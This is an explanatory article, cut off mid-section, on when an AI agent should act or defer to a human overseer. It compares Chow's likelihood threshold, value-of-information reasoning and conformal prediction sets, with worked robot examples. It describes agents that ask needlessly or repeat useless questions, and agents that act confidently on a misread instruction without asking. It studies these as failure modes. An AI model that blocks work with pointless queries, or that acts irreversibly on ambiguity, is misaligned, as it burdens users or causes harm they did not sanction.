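# When an AI agent should ask a human: action likelihood compared with conformal sets, value gaps and learned deferral

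## Setting out the choice between acting and asking

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts to the results. Examples include a robot arm clearing a table and a language model booking a flight through an airline's website. Many such agents can also refer a decision to an overseer, usually a person, who picks an option, corrects the agent or takes over. This can help when people leave things out of their instructions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London that mentions no budget, departure time or limit on layovers. If the agent acts anyway, it may buy the wrong ticket, but asking about every detail would wear out the user. The rule that determines whether the agent acts or asks is called its trigger.

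The overseer need not be human. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a robot planner that asks a person for help when it is unsure, but their set-up allows any other supervising agent in that role. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained language models to choose, before attempting a question, between solving it and handing it to a stronger model. Help then uses computing time or money instead of a person's attention, but the agent still chooses between acting alone and getting help.

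### Likelihood, value and the cost of asking

An agent's policy is the function that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as π(· | g, h, m), where g is the task goal, h is the interaction history and m is the agent's stored memory. When the agent picks from a list of K options, the policy gives each option a probability, and the K probabilities add up to 1. When the action is continuous, such as the position of a gripper, the policy instead gives a density, which can exceed 1 and changes with the unit of measurement. Both the probability and the density are called the action likelihood.

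There is more than one way to get such a number from a language model. Ren and colleagues found that the probability of a whole written plan is a poor score because it depends heavily on the plan's length. Their planner instead labels candidate next steps with letters and uses the probability of each letter. One of the methods Dong and colleagues use for comparison is simpler, as the model just outputs its confidence in words or numbers.

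An action's likelihood measures how strongly the policy favours it. Its value, written Q, is how well things are expected to go if the agent takes the action and continues from there. A value gap is the difference in value between two actions. When two actions are almost equally likely, the gap between them can be large or zero.

The penalty for asking has to be in the same units as the values so that the two can be compared, which is often difficult in practice. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the harm from an error and the penalty for declining to answer may be in different physical units. The penalty can also have several parts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) subtracts one penalty for putting the question and another for answering it. *When Should AI Agents Ask*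 (2026) shows how much the size of the penalty matters, using a model of an agent that can search for missing information itself before asking. In its worked example, the agent asks at once when the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after one failed search when it is 3, after three when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

"Multimodal" has two meanings in this literature. It often describes agents that take several kinds of input, such as those Chen and colleagues survey, which take in language, images, interface states and the output of software tools. In statistics, a mode is a peak, and a multimodal policy is one whose action distribution has several separate peaks, as when a robot could pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not through the middle. This second meaning is the one that matters for deciding when to ask. A system that takes in both images and text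 is a vision-language policy, however many peaks its action distribution has.

"Coverage" is more confusing, since both meanings apply to the same kind of system. Franc and colleagues use it for the probability that a system accepts a case and answers it, while Ren and colleagues use it for the probability that a set of options contains the right one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a single list of metrics. Clearer names are "answered share" for how often the system answers and "set coverage" for how often the set contains the right option. A system that answers 70 out of 100 cases has an answered share of 0.7. If it also produces a set of options for each case, and 90 of the 100 sets contain the right one, its set coverage is 0.9.

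### The likelihood trigger and Chow's rule

The simplest trigger for asking uses only the probability of the policy's most likely option. If that probability is below a threshold, the agent asks; otherwise it acts. Dong and colleagues used this trigger as a baseline and had to tune the threshold by hand for each task and each penalty for asking.

A principled way to set the threshold for asking a human existed long before language models. Engineers building machines to read hand-printed forms had to decide how doubtful a character must be before the machine passed it to a human typist. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the theory to C. K. Chow's work of 1957. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow found the best rule both for a fixed penalty per abstention and for a cap on how often the system may abstain. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum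 Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), relates the error rate to the rejection rate and shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejections alone.

The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose exactly one of the K options is right. Acting on the right option costs nothing, acting on any wrong one costs 1, and asking costs c, after which the overseer supplies the right answer. Let p be the probability that the agent's top option is the right one. Acting on that option then has an expected cost of

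(p × 0) + ((1 − p) × 1) = 1 − p.

Any other option has a lower probability of being right and so a higher expected cost, which means that the top option is the only one worth comparing with asking. Asking costs c. It is therefore cheaper to ask when c is less than 1 − p, which is to say:

**ask when p < 1 − c.**

When p = 1 − c, acting and asking have the same expected loss, so either will do. The expected loss over many cases is the average of the expected losses in each, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss every time gives the lowest average possible for any rule that uses the same probabilities.

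With an asking cost of 0.05, the threshold is 0.95. An agent whose top option has a probability of 0.90 expects to lose 0.10 by acting and 0.05 by asking, so it asks. At 0.97 it expects to lose only 0.03 by acting, so it acts. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with an asking cost of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8, and notes that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is clear which side of the threshold it falls on. The system answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The top probability among K options is at least 1/K, so when the asking cost is above 1 − 1/K, acting on the top option always has a lower expected loss than asking. For two options, this limit is 0.5.

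Franc and colleagues give a more general form of the rule that works with any table of losses: find the option with the lowest expected loss, and abstain if that loss is greater than the loss assigned to abstaining. Someone who cannot assign a loss to asking could instead fix a tolerable level of error on the answered cases and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimize the errors. They proved that both aims lead to a threshold on the same expected loss, with at most a random choice for cases that land exactly on it.

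### What the derivation assumes

Chow's rule is a theorem that holds under five conditions: there is one right answer, the probabilities are calibrated, all errors are equally bad, the overseer is always right, and there is only one decision to make. A classifier that reads postcodes meets these conditions fairly well, but agents often do not.

If there is only one right answer, the probability left over after the top option is the probability of a mistake. But if two options are equally good and each has probability 0.5, choosing either one is not a mistake, even though 0.5 is left over. Lin and colleagues point out that, for agents in general, a spread-out policy may reflect harmless variety among valid actions. Ren and colleagues begin by assuming a single correct plan, and separately extend their method to cases with several acceptable plans.

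A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that its choice is right in 80% of the cases where it gives that choice a probability of 0.8. Chow's p is the probability that a choice is right, while a policy's likelihood is the probability that an action is chosen, so treating the likelihood as p requires evidence. Even in ordinary classification, stated probabilities rarely match the frequencies exactly. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the probability estimates contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results with it on remote-sensing images. Calibration also does not guarantee usefulness. Lin and colleagues note that a system that reports its overall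 success rate every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish hard cases from easy ones.

The assumption that all errors are equally bad is easier to fix. Suppose every mistake in a given situation carries a loss of L instead of 1. Acting then has an expected loss of L × (1 − p), and the agent should ask when p is below 1 − c/L. This threshold rises with L, and when L is smaller than c it falls below zero, so the agent should never ask. Dong and colleagues vary the stakes in a guessing game with two versions, where naming the right animal is worth 1 point and naming the right medical condition is worth 10. At a confidence of 0.9, the expected loss from guessing is 0.1 points for the animal and 1 point for the medical condition, but a single confidence threshold treats both guesses the same.

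Asking is less attractive when the overseer makes mistakes. If the overseer picks a wrong option with probability e, the average loss from asking is c + e and Chow's threshold falls to 1 − c − e. With c at 0.05 and e at 0.10, the agent should ask below 0.85 instead of below 0.95. Interruptions can also do damage. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied language-model critics that step in while another model is working. Let r be the share of failing runs that the critic rescues, d the share of successful runs that it spoils, and p, here, the agent's failure rate. Stepping in rescues a share p × r of all runs and spoils a share (1 − p) × d, so it helps overall only when p is greater than d/(r + d). A critic that rescues 20% of failing runs and spoils 10% of successful ones would therefore do more harm than good to any agent that fails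 less than a third of the time. In the experiments, intervention consistently made agents worse where they were already succeeding often. Even with an ideal critic, the gains elsewhere were only about 1 to 3 percentage points. A person who knows what they want differs from a machine critic, but the same arithmetic applies. Learned deferral rules account for the overseer's error rate.

Treating the choice as a single decision also overlooks that agents act in sequences, where the same probability of error can have very different consequences at different points. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which is not. Help can also arrive too late. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, describe two moments in an agent's work with the same risk score of 0.82. At one, a handoff can still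 save the task, while at the other the task is lost whoever takes over, and the best course is to quit. Acting can also give an agent information it would otherwise have to ask for. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* counts the information that an agent gains when the user corrects a wrong action. For actions that take little effort and are easy to reverse, this may be a better way to find out than asking.

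### Four cases and their right decisions

Dropping Chow's assumptions leaves a more basic comparison, between what the agent can expect if it acts and what it can expect if it asks. The value of asking is the second minus the first, before the cost of asking comes off:

value of asking = expected outcome after asking − expected outcome of acting now.

The agent should ask when the expected gain from an answer is greater than the cost of asking. Dong and colleagues compute this gain by averaging the value of the best action after each possible answer, then subtracting the value of the best action available without an answer. Zhang and colleagues use a similar difference between action values, but they include the cost of intervening in the values, so any positive difference is a reason to intervene. Keeping the cost separate makes it easier to see the effect of changing it.

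Four small cases with illustrative numbers show how the comparison works. Outcomes range in value from 0 (serious harm) to 1 (a task done well). Asking subtracts 0.05 from the outcome's value, and the overseer always picks the best option. An agent that does not ask takes the option with the highest likelihood, or either one in a tie.

**Case A, two good grasps.** A robot can pick up a mug in two ways. The policy gives each a likelihood of 0.5, and each is worth 0.95. Whichever grasp the overseer picks, the result is worth the same as what the robot would have achieved alone, so the value of asking is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general principle that an answer cannot have positive value as information unless it changes the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its later actions. Authorization is included because some questions are requests for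 permission. The robot doesn't need permission for either grasp, so it should act without asking.

**Case B is a confident mistake.** The person asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two on the counter, one metal and one plastic. This situation comes from Ren and colleagues. The policy gives the metal bowl a likelihood of 0.97 and the plastic bowl 0.03. Microwaving the metal bowl has a value of 0.10, and microwaving the plastic bowl has a value of 0.95. Without asking, the robot takes the metal bowl. The value of asking is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which is seventeen times the cost of asking, so the robot should ask.

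In **Case C**, the person's wish is unclear and it matters. The robot has to put an item in one of two bins, and the instruction does not specify which. The likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.4, which here are accurate beliefs about what the person wants. The right bin is worth 0.95 and the wrong one 0.60. Acting now is worth (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.60) = 0.81, while asking would give 0.95. The value of asking is therefore 0.14, so the robot should ask.

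**Case D, an unclear wish that hardly matters.** The person would like one of two drinks. The likelihoods are again 0.6 and 0.4 and are accurate, but the person would be almost as happy with either drink: the right one is worth 0.95 and the wrong one 0.92. Acting now is worth (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.92) = 0.938. The value of asking is therefore 0.95 − 0.938 = 0.012, less than a quarter of the penalty for asking, so the robot should bring the likelier drink without asking.

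| Case | Likelihoods | Acting now | After asking | Value of asking | Less the cost of 0.05 | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two good grasps | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.05 | Act |
| B: metal or plastic bowl | 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Ask |
| C: two bins | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.09 | Ask |
| D: two drinks | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.938 | 0.95 | 0.012 | −0.038 | Act |

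The plain likelihood trigger, with Chow's threshold of 0.95 for an asking penalty of 0.05, gives the right result only for the bins. The version of the rule that accounts for stakes gives the right result for both the bins and the drinks. The value gap between the right bin and the wrong bin is 0.35, so the threshold is 1 − 0.05/0.35, or about 0.86. The likelihood of 0.6 is well below that, so the agent should ask. The gap between the two drinks is 0.03, which is smaller than the penalty for asking, so the agent should not ask, however uncertain it is.

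All four decisions stay the same for any asking penalty between 0.012 and 0.14. Below that range the robot should also ask about the drinks, and above it the robot should act on the bins without asking. The assumption that the overseer is perfect matters more for the bins than for the bowls. If the overseer chose correctly less than about 74% of the time, asking about the bins would not be worthwhile, because the value of the outcome after asking would fall below 0.86, the value of acting now plus the penalty for asking. Asking about the bowls would be worthwhile even if the overseer were right only 6% of the time.

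The bowls are the hardest of the four cases because of another difference from the bins and the drinks. The 0.85 comes from the true values, and a robot that knew them would pick up the plastic bowl without asking. Suppose instead that the robot treats its likelihoods as accurate beliefs about which bowl is right, with the right bowl worth 0.95 and the wrong one 0.10. It then estimates that acting now is worth (0.97 × 0.95) + (0.03 × 0.10) = 0.9245. That makes the value of asking 0.0255, about half the cost, so the robot doesn't ask and puts the metal bowl in the microwave.

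## Checking what action likelihood measures

Lowering the threshold from Chow's 0.95 to 0.8 changes none of the robot's four decisions. It still asks about the mug (0.5), the bins (0.6) and the drinks (0.6) and acts on the bowls (0.97), and only its decision about the bins is correct.

Other thresholds do little better. At 0.5 or lower, the robot never asks, which is right for the mug and the drinks. Between 0.5 and 0.6, it asks only about the mug, so it gets only the drinks right. Above 0.97, it always asks, which is right for the bowls and the bins. No threshold gets more than two of the four cases right, and a robot could match that without using the likelihood, by always asking or never asking.

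### Identical likelihoods, opposite decisions

Any rule that takes only the likelihoods as input, not just a threshold, gets at least one of the bins and drinks cases wrong, however complicated it is. The policy gives likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases, so the rule has to treat them alike, but the robot should ask about the bins and not about the drinks. Randomizing doesn't help. A robot that asks with probability q is right about the bins with probability q and about the drinks with probability 1 − q, so it averages one correct decision out of two whatever q is.

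Better calibration doesn't help either, because the likelihoods in both cases are already accurate beliefs about what the person wants. The cases differ in how much worse the wrong option is (0.35 for the bins and 0.03 for the drinks), which the likelihoods don't measure.

How much this matters depends on the mix of cases. Acting on the bins without asking loses 0.09, and asking about the drinks loses 0.038. If the two come up equally often, the best rule that uses only likelihood is to ask every time, which loses 0.019 per case on average. If fewer than about 30% of the cases are like the bins, it is better never to ask. A threshold tuned in one kitchen may therefore be wrong in another, even with the same robot and perfectly calibrated likelihoods.

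### Good actions with low likelihoods

The mug shows the simplest way for a good action to get a low likelihood. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) points out that when N answers are equally valid, each has a probability of 1/N. Two good grasps get 0.5 each, five get 0.2 and twenty get 0.05, although any of them would work. Similarly, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) notes that a robot's uncertainty over low-level actions does not always correspond to failure, since there are many ways to grasp a cup.

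Goloburda and colleagues tested the effect by writing each of 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several valid answers, and one missing a key piece of context. They tried 16 uncertainty scores on five language models, and all 16 became worse at singling out wrong answers when several answers were valid. The performance of one score, the probability of the whole answer, fell from 0.580 to 0.417, where 0 is random and 1 is a perfect ranking. They also cite earlier measurements in which the top answer's probability fell as the number of valid answers grew, while the total for all the valid answers stayed about the same. That total would be a better trigger for asking a human, but the agent can compute it only if it knows which answers are valid.

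Probability can also split between different descriptions of one action. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even when they mean the same thing. Suppose a language model plans where a robot should put a sponge. It gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 to three wordings of a plan to put it in the top drawer, and 0.10 to a plan to put it in the sink. The drawer's total is 0.90, but the likeliest single wording has only 0.40, so the robot asks.

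Splitting an action's probability across several wordings can change which action ranks first. If the drawer had 0.60 split evenly over three wordings and the sink had 0.40 in a single wording, the robot would choose the sink. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this can't happen if the total probability of all strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options on the list. With 0.60 on the drawer, 0.15 on the sink and 0.25 on unlisted strings, the gap is 0.45, so the choice of action is safe. The decision to ask can still be wrong. If all the unlisted strings are other descriptions of the drawer plan, the plan's real probability is 0.85, but the robot compares 0.60 with its threshold and asks anyway.

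The **length** of a description has a similar effect. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole description is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a description of four tokens has a probability of 0.81, one of five tokens has 0.77, and one of twenty has 0.36. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would act on the four-token description and ask about the other two.

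*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in a language model that translated, summarized and solved maths problems. In translation from German to English, output quality hardly changed with length, but uncertainty based on the probability of the whole output clearly rose. In maths, however, longer solutions were wrong more often. Some of the extra uncertainty about a long answer may therefore be justified, and a correction that removes all of it can discard useful information.

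Continuous actions have a different problem, because their likelihood is a density and its value depends on the unit. Suppose a policy spreads its choice of gripper position evenly over 2 centimetres. The density is 0.5 per centimetre, 0.05 per millimetre or 50 per metre. With a threshold of 0.8, a robot working in centimetres would ask a human, but the same robot working in metres would act. If the policy spreads a three-dimensional position evenly over a cube with 2-centimetre sides, the density is 0.125 per cubic centimetre or 125,000 per cubic metre.

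An engineer can fix this by converting the threshold along with the unit. Other changes of description are harder to undo, because they also change which actions have the higher density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the standard formula for replacing a variable x by f(x):

new density at f(x) = old density at x ÷ |f′(x)|.

Suppose a robot pushes an object at a speed v between 0 and 1, with probability density 2v. A push at 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and a push at 0.1 has a density of 0.2. The same pushes can be described by v², which is proportional to their energy. The derivative of v² is 2v, so the new density is 2v ÷ 2v = 1 for every push. Changing from v to v² makes the slow push go from one ninth as likely as the fast push to equally likely, although the robot does the same thing. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable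 change of description can give each point almost any density, even when the model of the data is perfect.

Ratios partly solve this problem. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) notes that a likelihood ratio stays the same when the coordinates change. This is true when two models each give a density to the same point, because both densities change by the same factor, but not when one policy gives densities to two different actions, as the pushes show. A trigger for continuous actions could therefore compare the policy's density for an action with a reference policy's density for the same action, but someone would first have to choose a sensible reference.

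### Bad actions with high likelihoods

All these effects make the agent ask too often. The mistake with the bowls is more dangerous, because the policy assigns a likelihood of 0.97 to the action that damages the microwave. A threshold high enough to catch this mistake would also make the robot ask about nearly everything else.

Recalibration doesn't solve this if familiar and unfamiliar situations get the same likelihood. Suppose a robot gives its top action a likelihood of 0.97 in 100 situations. It is right 97% of the time in the 90 familiar situations and 40% of the time in the 10 unfamiliar ones, or about 91% overall. Recalibration would therefore replace 0.97 with 0.91 in all 100. Under Chow's rule with an asking penalty of 0.05, the robot would ask in none of the situations before recalibration and in all of them afterwards, although it should ask only in the 10 unfamiliar ones.

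*Position*, a paper written for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this is a general weakness of current methods, because they mostly measure how consistent a model's outputs are, not whether they are correct. A model that makes the same mistake every time therefore looks certain. This happened in the experiment by Goloburda and colleagues, where the models nearly always picked one reading of an ambiguous question and answered it without asking for clarification. Their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on ordinary questions they got wrong.

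The list of options can also create false confidence. Yuan and colleagues use a vision-language model to choose among actions sampled from a robot's policy. In one example, a person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of the person's dominant hand. If every sampled action uses the right-hand hole, the model puts nearly all of its probability there, although the person may be left-handed. They found that adding a "none of the above" option was not enough, and that they had to make the model first consider what the person might want.

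A separate check for unfamiliar situations could model how likely the robot's camera image is, but Le Lan and Dinh warn against relying on density here as well. They cite studies in which models trained on a standard collection of small photographs failed to flag pictures of house numbers as unusual. Their own result implies that a more accurate model would not guarantee success, because an image's density also depends on how the image is represented.

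Even an accurate likelihood leaves out the stakes, including whether the agent can undo a mistake. Suppose an action has a 0.9 chance of being right and asking a human carries a loss of 0.05. If undoing a mistake carries a loss of 0.02, the expected loss from acting is 0.002. If the mistake is permanent and carries a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.1, twice the loss from asking. According to Lin and colleagues, the main trouble with agents' mistakes is that agents make them early, confidently and irreversibly. A likelihood trigger is poorly suited to catching such mistakes.

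### Uncertainty that an answer can remove

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more knowledge would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task, and in its classic form more data doesn't remove it. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. A clear question about an obscure fact produces epistemic uncertainty, while a question about who won "the championship" produces aleatoric uncertainty if it doesn't say which championship.

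An agent shouldn't ask only when its uncertainty is epistemic, because an unclear instruction counts as aleatoric on this definition even though the person who gave it can clear it up in a few words. Goloburda and colleagues make this objection and instead distinguish missing knowledge, unclear input and variety among valid outputs. The mug is a case of harmless variety. The instructions for the bins, drinks and bowls are unclear, although the policy's likelihood doesn't show this for the bowls.

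A likelihood of 0.5 could come from any of these sources, and each calls for a different response. If the agent lacks a fact, it may be able to look it up. If the instruction is unclear, the person may be the only one who knows the answer. If several actions are equally good, the agent should pick one. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that existing uncertainty scores work well on unambiguous questions but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones. Many published tests use only unambiguous questions, so a good result there is weak evidence of how a trigger will handle the instructions people actually give.

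An agent could instead look for ambiguity before it chooses an action. *From Answers to Interpretations* proposes measuring ambiguity from the plausible readings of a request, without generating any answers, because variation among answers can hide or exaggerate ambiguity. If this worked well, it would find two readings of "the bowl", however confident the policy was, and only one reading of a request for the mug. It would still find two readings in each of the bins and drinks cases, so the agent would also need to know the stakes.

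### The jail cell

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a striking example of how badly things can go when a learner confuses harmless variety with something worth asking about. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches an expert and tries to work out which rewards the expert is pursuing. In the active version, it also chooses where the expert should start the next demonstration. An earlier method picks the starting points from which it expects the expert's actions to have the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

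H = −Σ p × log₂ p.

It is 0 when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely.

The test world is a grid with a goal worth 100 points and patches of mud, water and lava, whose penalties the learner has to discover. One corner is a jail cell. An agent that starts there can never leave, so all its actions are equally good, or equally useless. Bajgar and colleagues model the expert with a formula that is common in this field:

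probability of action a = exp(βQ(a)) ÷ Σ exp(βQ(b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and β controls how reliably the expert picks the best one. When all the values are equal, all the probabilities are equal and the entropy is as high as it can be. The entropy method therefore asks for a demonstration in the jail cell. The demonstration teaches it nothing, the entropy stays the same, and it asks for the jail cell again. It never learned anything useful. The two methods that Bajgar and colleagues propose, which estimate how much a demonstration would teach, found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

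The problem can also arise without an artificial feature like the jail. Bajgar and colleagues note that a state with three equally good actions (1.58 bits of entropy) outranks a state where one of two actions is best and the learner doesn't know which (1 bit). On grids with random rewards and no jail cell, the entropy method made progress at first but largely stalled after about 50 queries, because it kept returning to states where several actions were similarly good.

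They also show that an older method can waste queries on a state where the best action is already clear, because it measures how uncertain the learner is about the expert's exact probability of choosing each action. In their example, one action is certainly the best, but its reward could be 5 or 7, against 1 for the alternative. With β = 2, the expert would choose it either 99.97% or 99.999% of the time. The method queries this state to find out which, rather than querying a state where the learner is unsure which action is better.

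These experiments concern which demonstrations to request during training, whereas a deployed agent has to decide whether to interrupt someone about its next action. The same reasoning applies because a question is useful in either setting only if the answer could improve what the agent does. An answer about the jail cell, or about which of two good grasps to use, can't do that. A deployed agent can repeat useless questions too. If the overseer says that either grasp is fine and nobody updates the policy, the likelihoods are still 0.5 and 0.5 the next time the robot sees a mug, and it asks again.

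One objection to the argument from the bins and the drinks is that an agent's likelihoods would contain information about values if its own policy followed the expert's formula with a fixed β. The expected values are 0.81 and 0.74 for the two bins, with the likelier bin first, and 0.938 and 0.932 for the drinks. With β = 20, the top likelihood would be 0.802 for the bins and 0.53 for the drinks. The two cases now look different, but a robot with a threshold of 0.8 would act on the bins and ask about the drinks, which is wrong both times. The top likelihood is lowest where the choice matters least, so asking when it is low is still the wrong rule, even if likelihood reflects value.

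### What entropy, margins and length normalization repair

Entropy and the margin, which is the gap between the two highest likelihoods, are popular replacements for the top likelihood. Neither adds anything in the four cases, because with two options the top likelihood determines both, and all three scores always rank cases in the same order. The mug has an entropy of 1 bit and a margin of 0, the bins and the drinks both have 0.97 bits and 0.2, and the bowls have 0.19 bits and 0.94. The argument from the bins and the drinks also applies to these scores and to anything else computed from the likelihoods alone.

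With more than two options, the scores can disagree. A policy that gives two actions 0.5 each has the same top likelihood as a policy that gives one action 0.5 and five others 0.1 each. The second policy is less certain by entropy, which rises from 1 to 2.16 bits, but more certain by margin, which rises from 0 to 0.4. The margin is useful if the five unlikely actions can be ignored, and entropy is useful if they are serious possibilities, so we can't tell which score is better without knowing what the actions are worth.

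Entropy can deal with paraphrases if someone first groups the outputs by meaning. In the sponge example, the four wordings have an entropy of 1.85 bits, but the two groups, drawer and sink, have only 0.47. Ren and colleagues describe a method that samples many outputs and groups them this way. The improvement comes from the grouping rather than from entropy itself, since grouping would also raise the top likelihood from 0.40 to 0.90. Without grouping, the margin is especially misleading, because the gap of only 0.10 is between two wordings of the same plan. Grouping doesn't help with the mug, where the two grasps are different actions.

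Length normalization averages over the tokens instead of multiplying their probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the normalized score is 0.95 at any length. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls this an ad hoc solution. Averaging can also hide uncertainty about a single word. For example, in a plan to move the metal bowl, "metal" might have a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The normalized score is then 0.78 for a description of five tokens and 0.93 for one of twenty. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot asks about the short description and acts on the long one, though the uncertainty about which bowl to move is the same.

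Vashurin and colleagues found this reversal in practice with two scores that average over tokens, which tended to show less uncertainty as outputs got longer. To correct for this, they fit a straight line between uncertainty and length and subtract the trend. Where quality really does change with length, they add that part of the trend back, which requires examples of known quality. Ren and colleagues also saw little benefit from normalization in their robot planner. In the tasks where option lengths varied most, the robot asked for help every time with either the raw or the normalized score, compared with 79% of the time when it chose among lettered options.

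| Cause of failure | Entropy | Margin | Length normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several equally good actions | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Several wordings of one action | Repaired after grouping by meaning | Repaired after grouping by meaning | Remains |
| Longer descriptions | Remains, and can reverse when averaged over tokens | Remains | Partly repaired, and can reverse |
| Units of continuous actions | Remains | Remains | Does not apply |
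| Confident mistakes | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Stakes and reversibility | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The entry on units applies to continuous entropy because it is the average negative logarithm of the density, which changes with the unit. For a gripper position spread evenly over 2 centimetres, the entropy is 1 bit if the robot measures in centimetres and about −5.6 bits if it measures in metres.

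### The case for likelihood

Despite these faults, likelihood is a reasonable place to start. The policy has already computed it by the time it picks an action, so using it takes almost no extra computation. Scores that compare many sampled outputs require running the model repeatedly, which is a drawback for a robot that has to move immediately. Likelihood also needs no labelled examples, although setting a sensible threshold requires some record of which actions turned out well.

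Action likelihood often tracks error. In tests by Goloburda and colleagues, the probability of the whole answer scored 0.580 on questions with a single right answer, where only the models' knowledge was in doubt. The best of the 16 uncertainty scores reached 0.644. When they mixed in questions with several answers and questions with missing context, the best result was 0.426 and answer probability got 0.415. More elaborate scores therefore gained very little over answer probability in the setting closest to ordinary use. Asking the agent how confident it is may not be an improvement either. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

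Some older results probably make likelihood look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) points out that many automatic methods of grading answers are biased by length. If the grader marks down long answers and the uncertainty score also rates them as doubtful, the two will agree because of length rather than correctness. The paper found that language-model graders agree better with human judgement, and in those comparisons, answer length alone came last as a measure of uncertainty. Goloburda and colleagues used a language model to grade answers, so this bias should affect their figures less.

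## Building a conformal set and asking when it holds several options

Chow's rule gives a usable threshold only when the likelihoods are calibrated, and an agent's likelihoods often are not. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold from labelled past cases, and it works however badly calibrated the likelihoods are. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022, *Conformal Risk Control*). It produces a conformal set, a shortlist of options that contains the right one at a rate the developer chooses. The agent takes the option if the shortlist has only one, and asks the overseer to choose if it has several.

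### The construction

The developer first chooses ε, the share of cases in which the set may miss the right option. The rest takes five steps:

1. Collect N past cases, each with its options, the policy's likelihood for every option, and a label for the right one.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the likelihood of the right option, so that a high score means the policy gave the right option little chance.
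3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. In a new case, put every option with a likelihood of at least 1 − q into the set.
5. Act if exactly one option is in the set, and ask otherwise.

Suppose there are 19 past cases and ε is 0.1. Then 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score. If the three largest scores are 0.64, 0.70 and 0.91, q is 0.70 and every option with a likelihood of 0.30 or more enters the set. A robot that gives three drawers likelihoods of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 has one drawer in its set, so it acts. If the likelihoods are 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07, two drawers enter the set, so the robot asks which one the person meant.

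A small ε requires many cases. With 19 cases and an ε of 0.01, the position is 19.8, which rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 scores. The set then has to include every option, so the robot always asks. The robot would need at least 99 cases to be able to exclude any options.

### Why the right option gets in

The proof assumes only that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Let s be the score of the new case, which is 1 minus the likelihood of its right option. The right option is in the set when its likelihood is at least 1 − q, that is, when s ≤ q.

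Now rank all 20 scores together, the 19 old ones and s. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes s equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. It is no larger than the 18th smallest old score exactly when it lands in one of the first 18 places. The probability of that is 18/20, or 0.9. For other values of N and ε, the same argument gives

set coverage = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ ÷ (N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

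Without ties, the coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(N + 1), so the sets are not much more conservative than the developer requested. Ties can only increase the coverage.

The proof does not require the likelihoods to be accurate. If they are poor, the right options get high scores, q rises and the sets grow. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced the language model in their planner with GPT-3.5, which favoured options labelled D and E over those labelled A and B. The planner still met its target of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

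### Only the top two likelihoods matter

Let p₁ be the highest likelihood and p₂ the second highest. The set has exactly one option when

p₁ ≥ 1 − q and p₂ < 1 − q.

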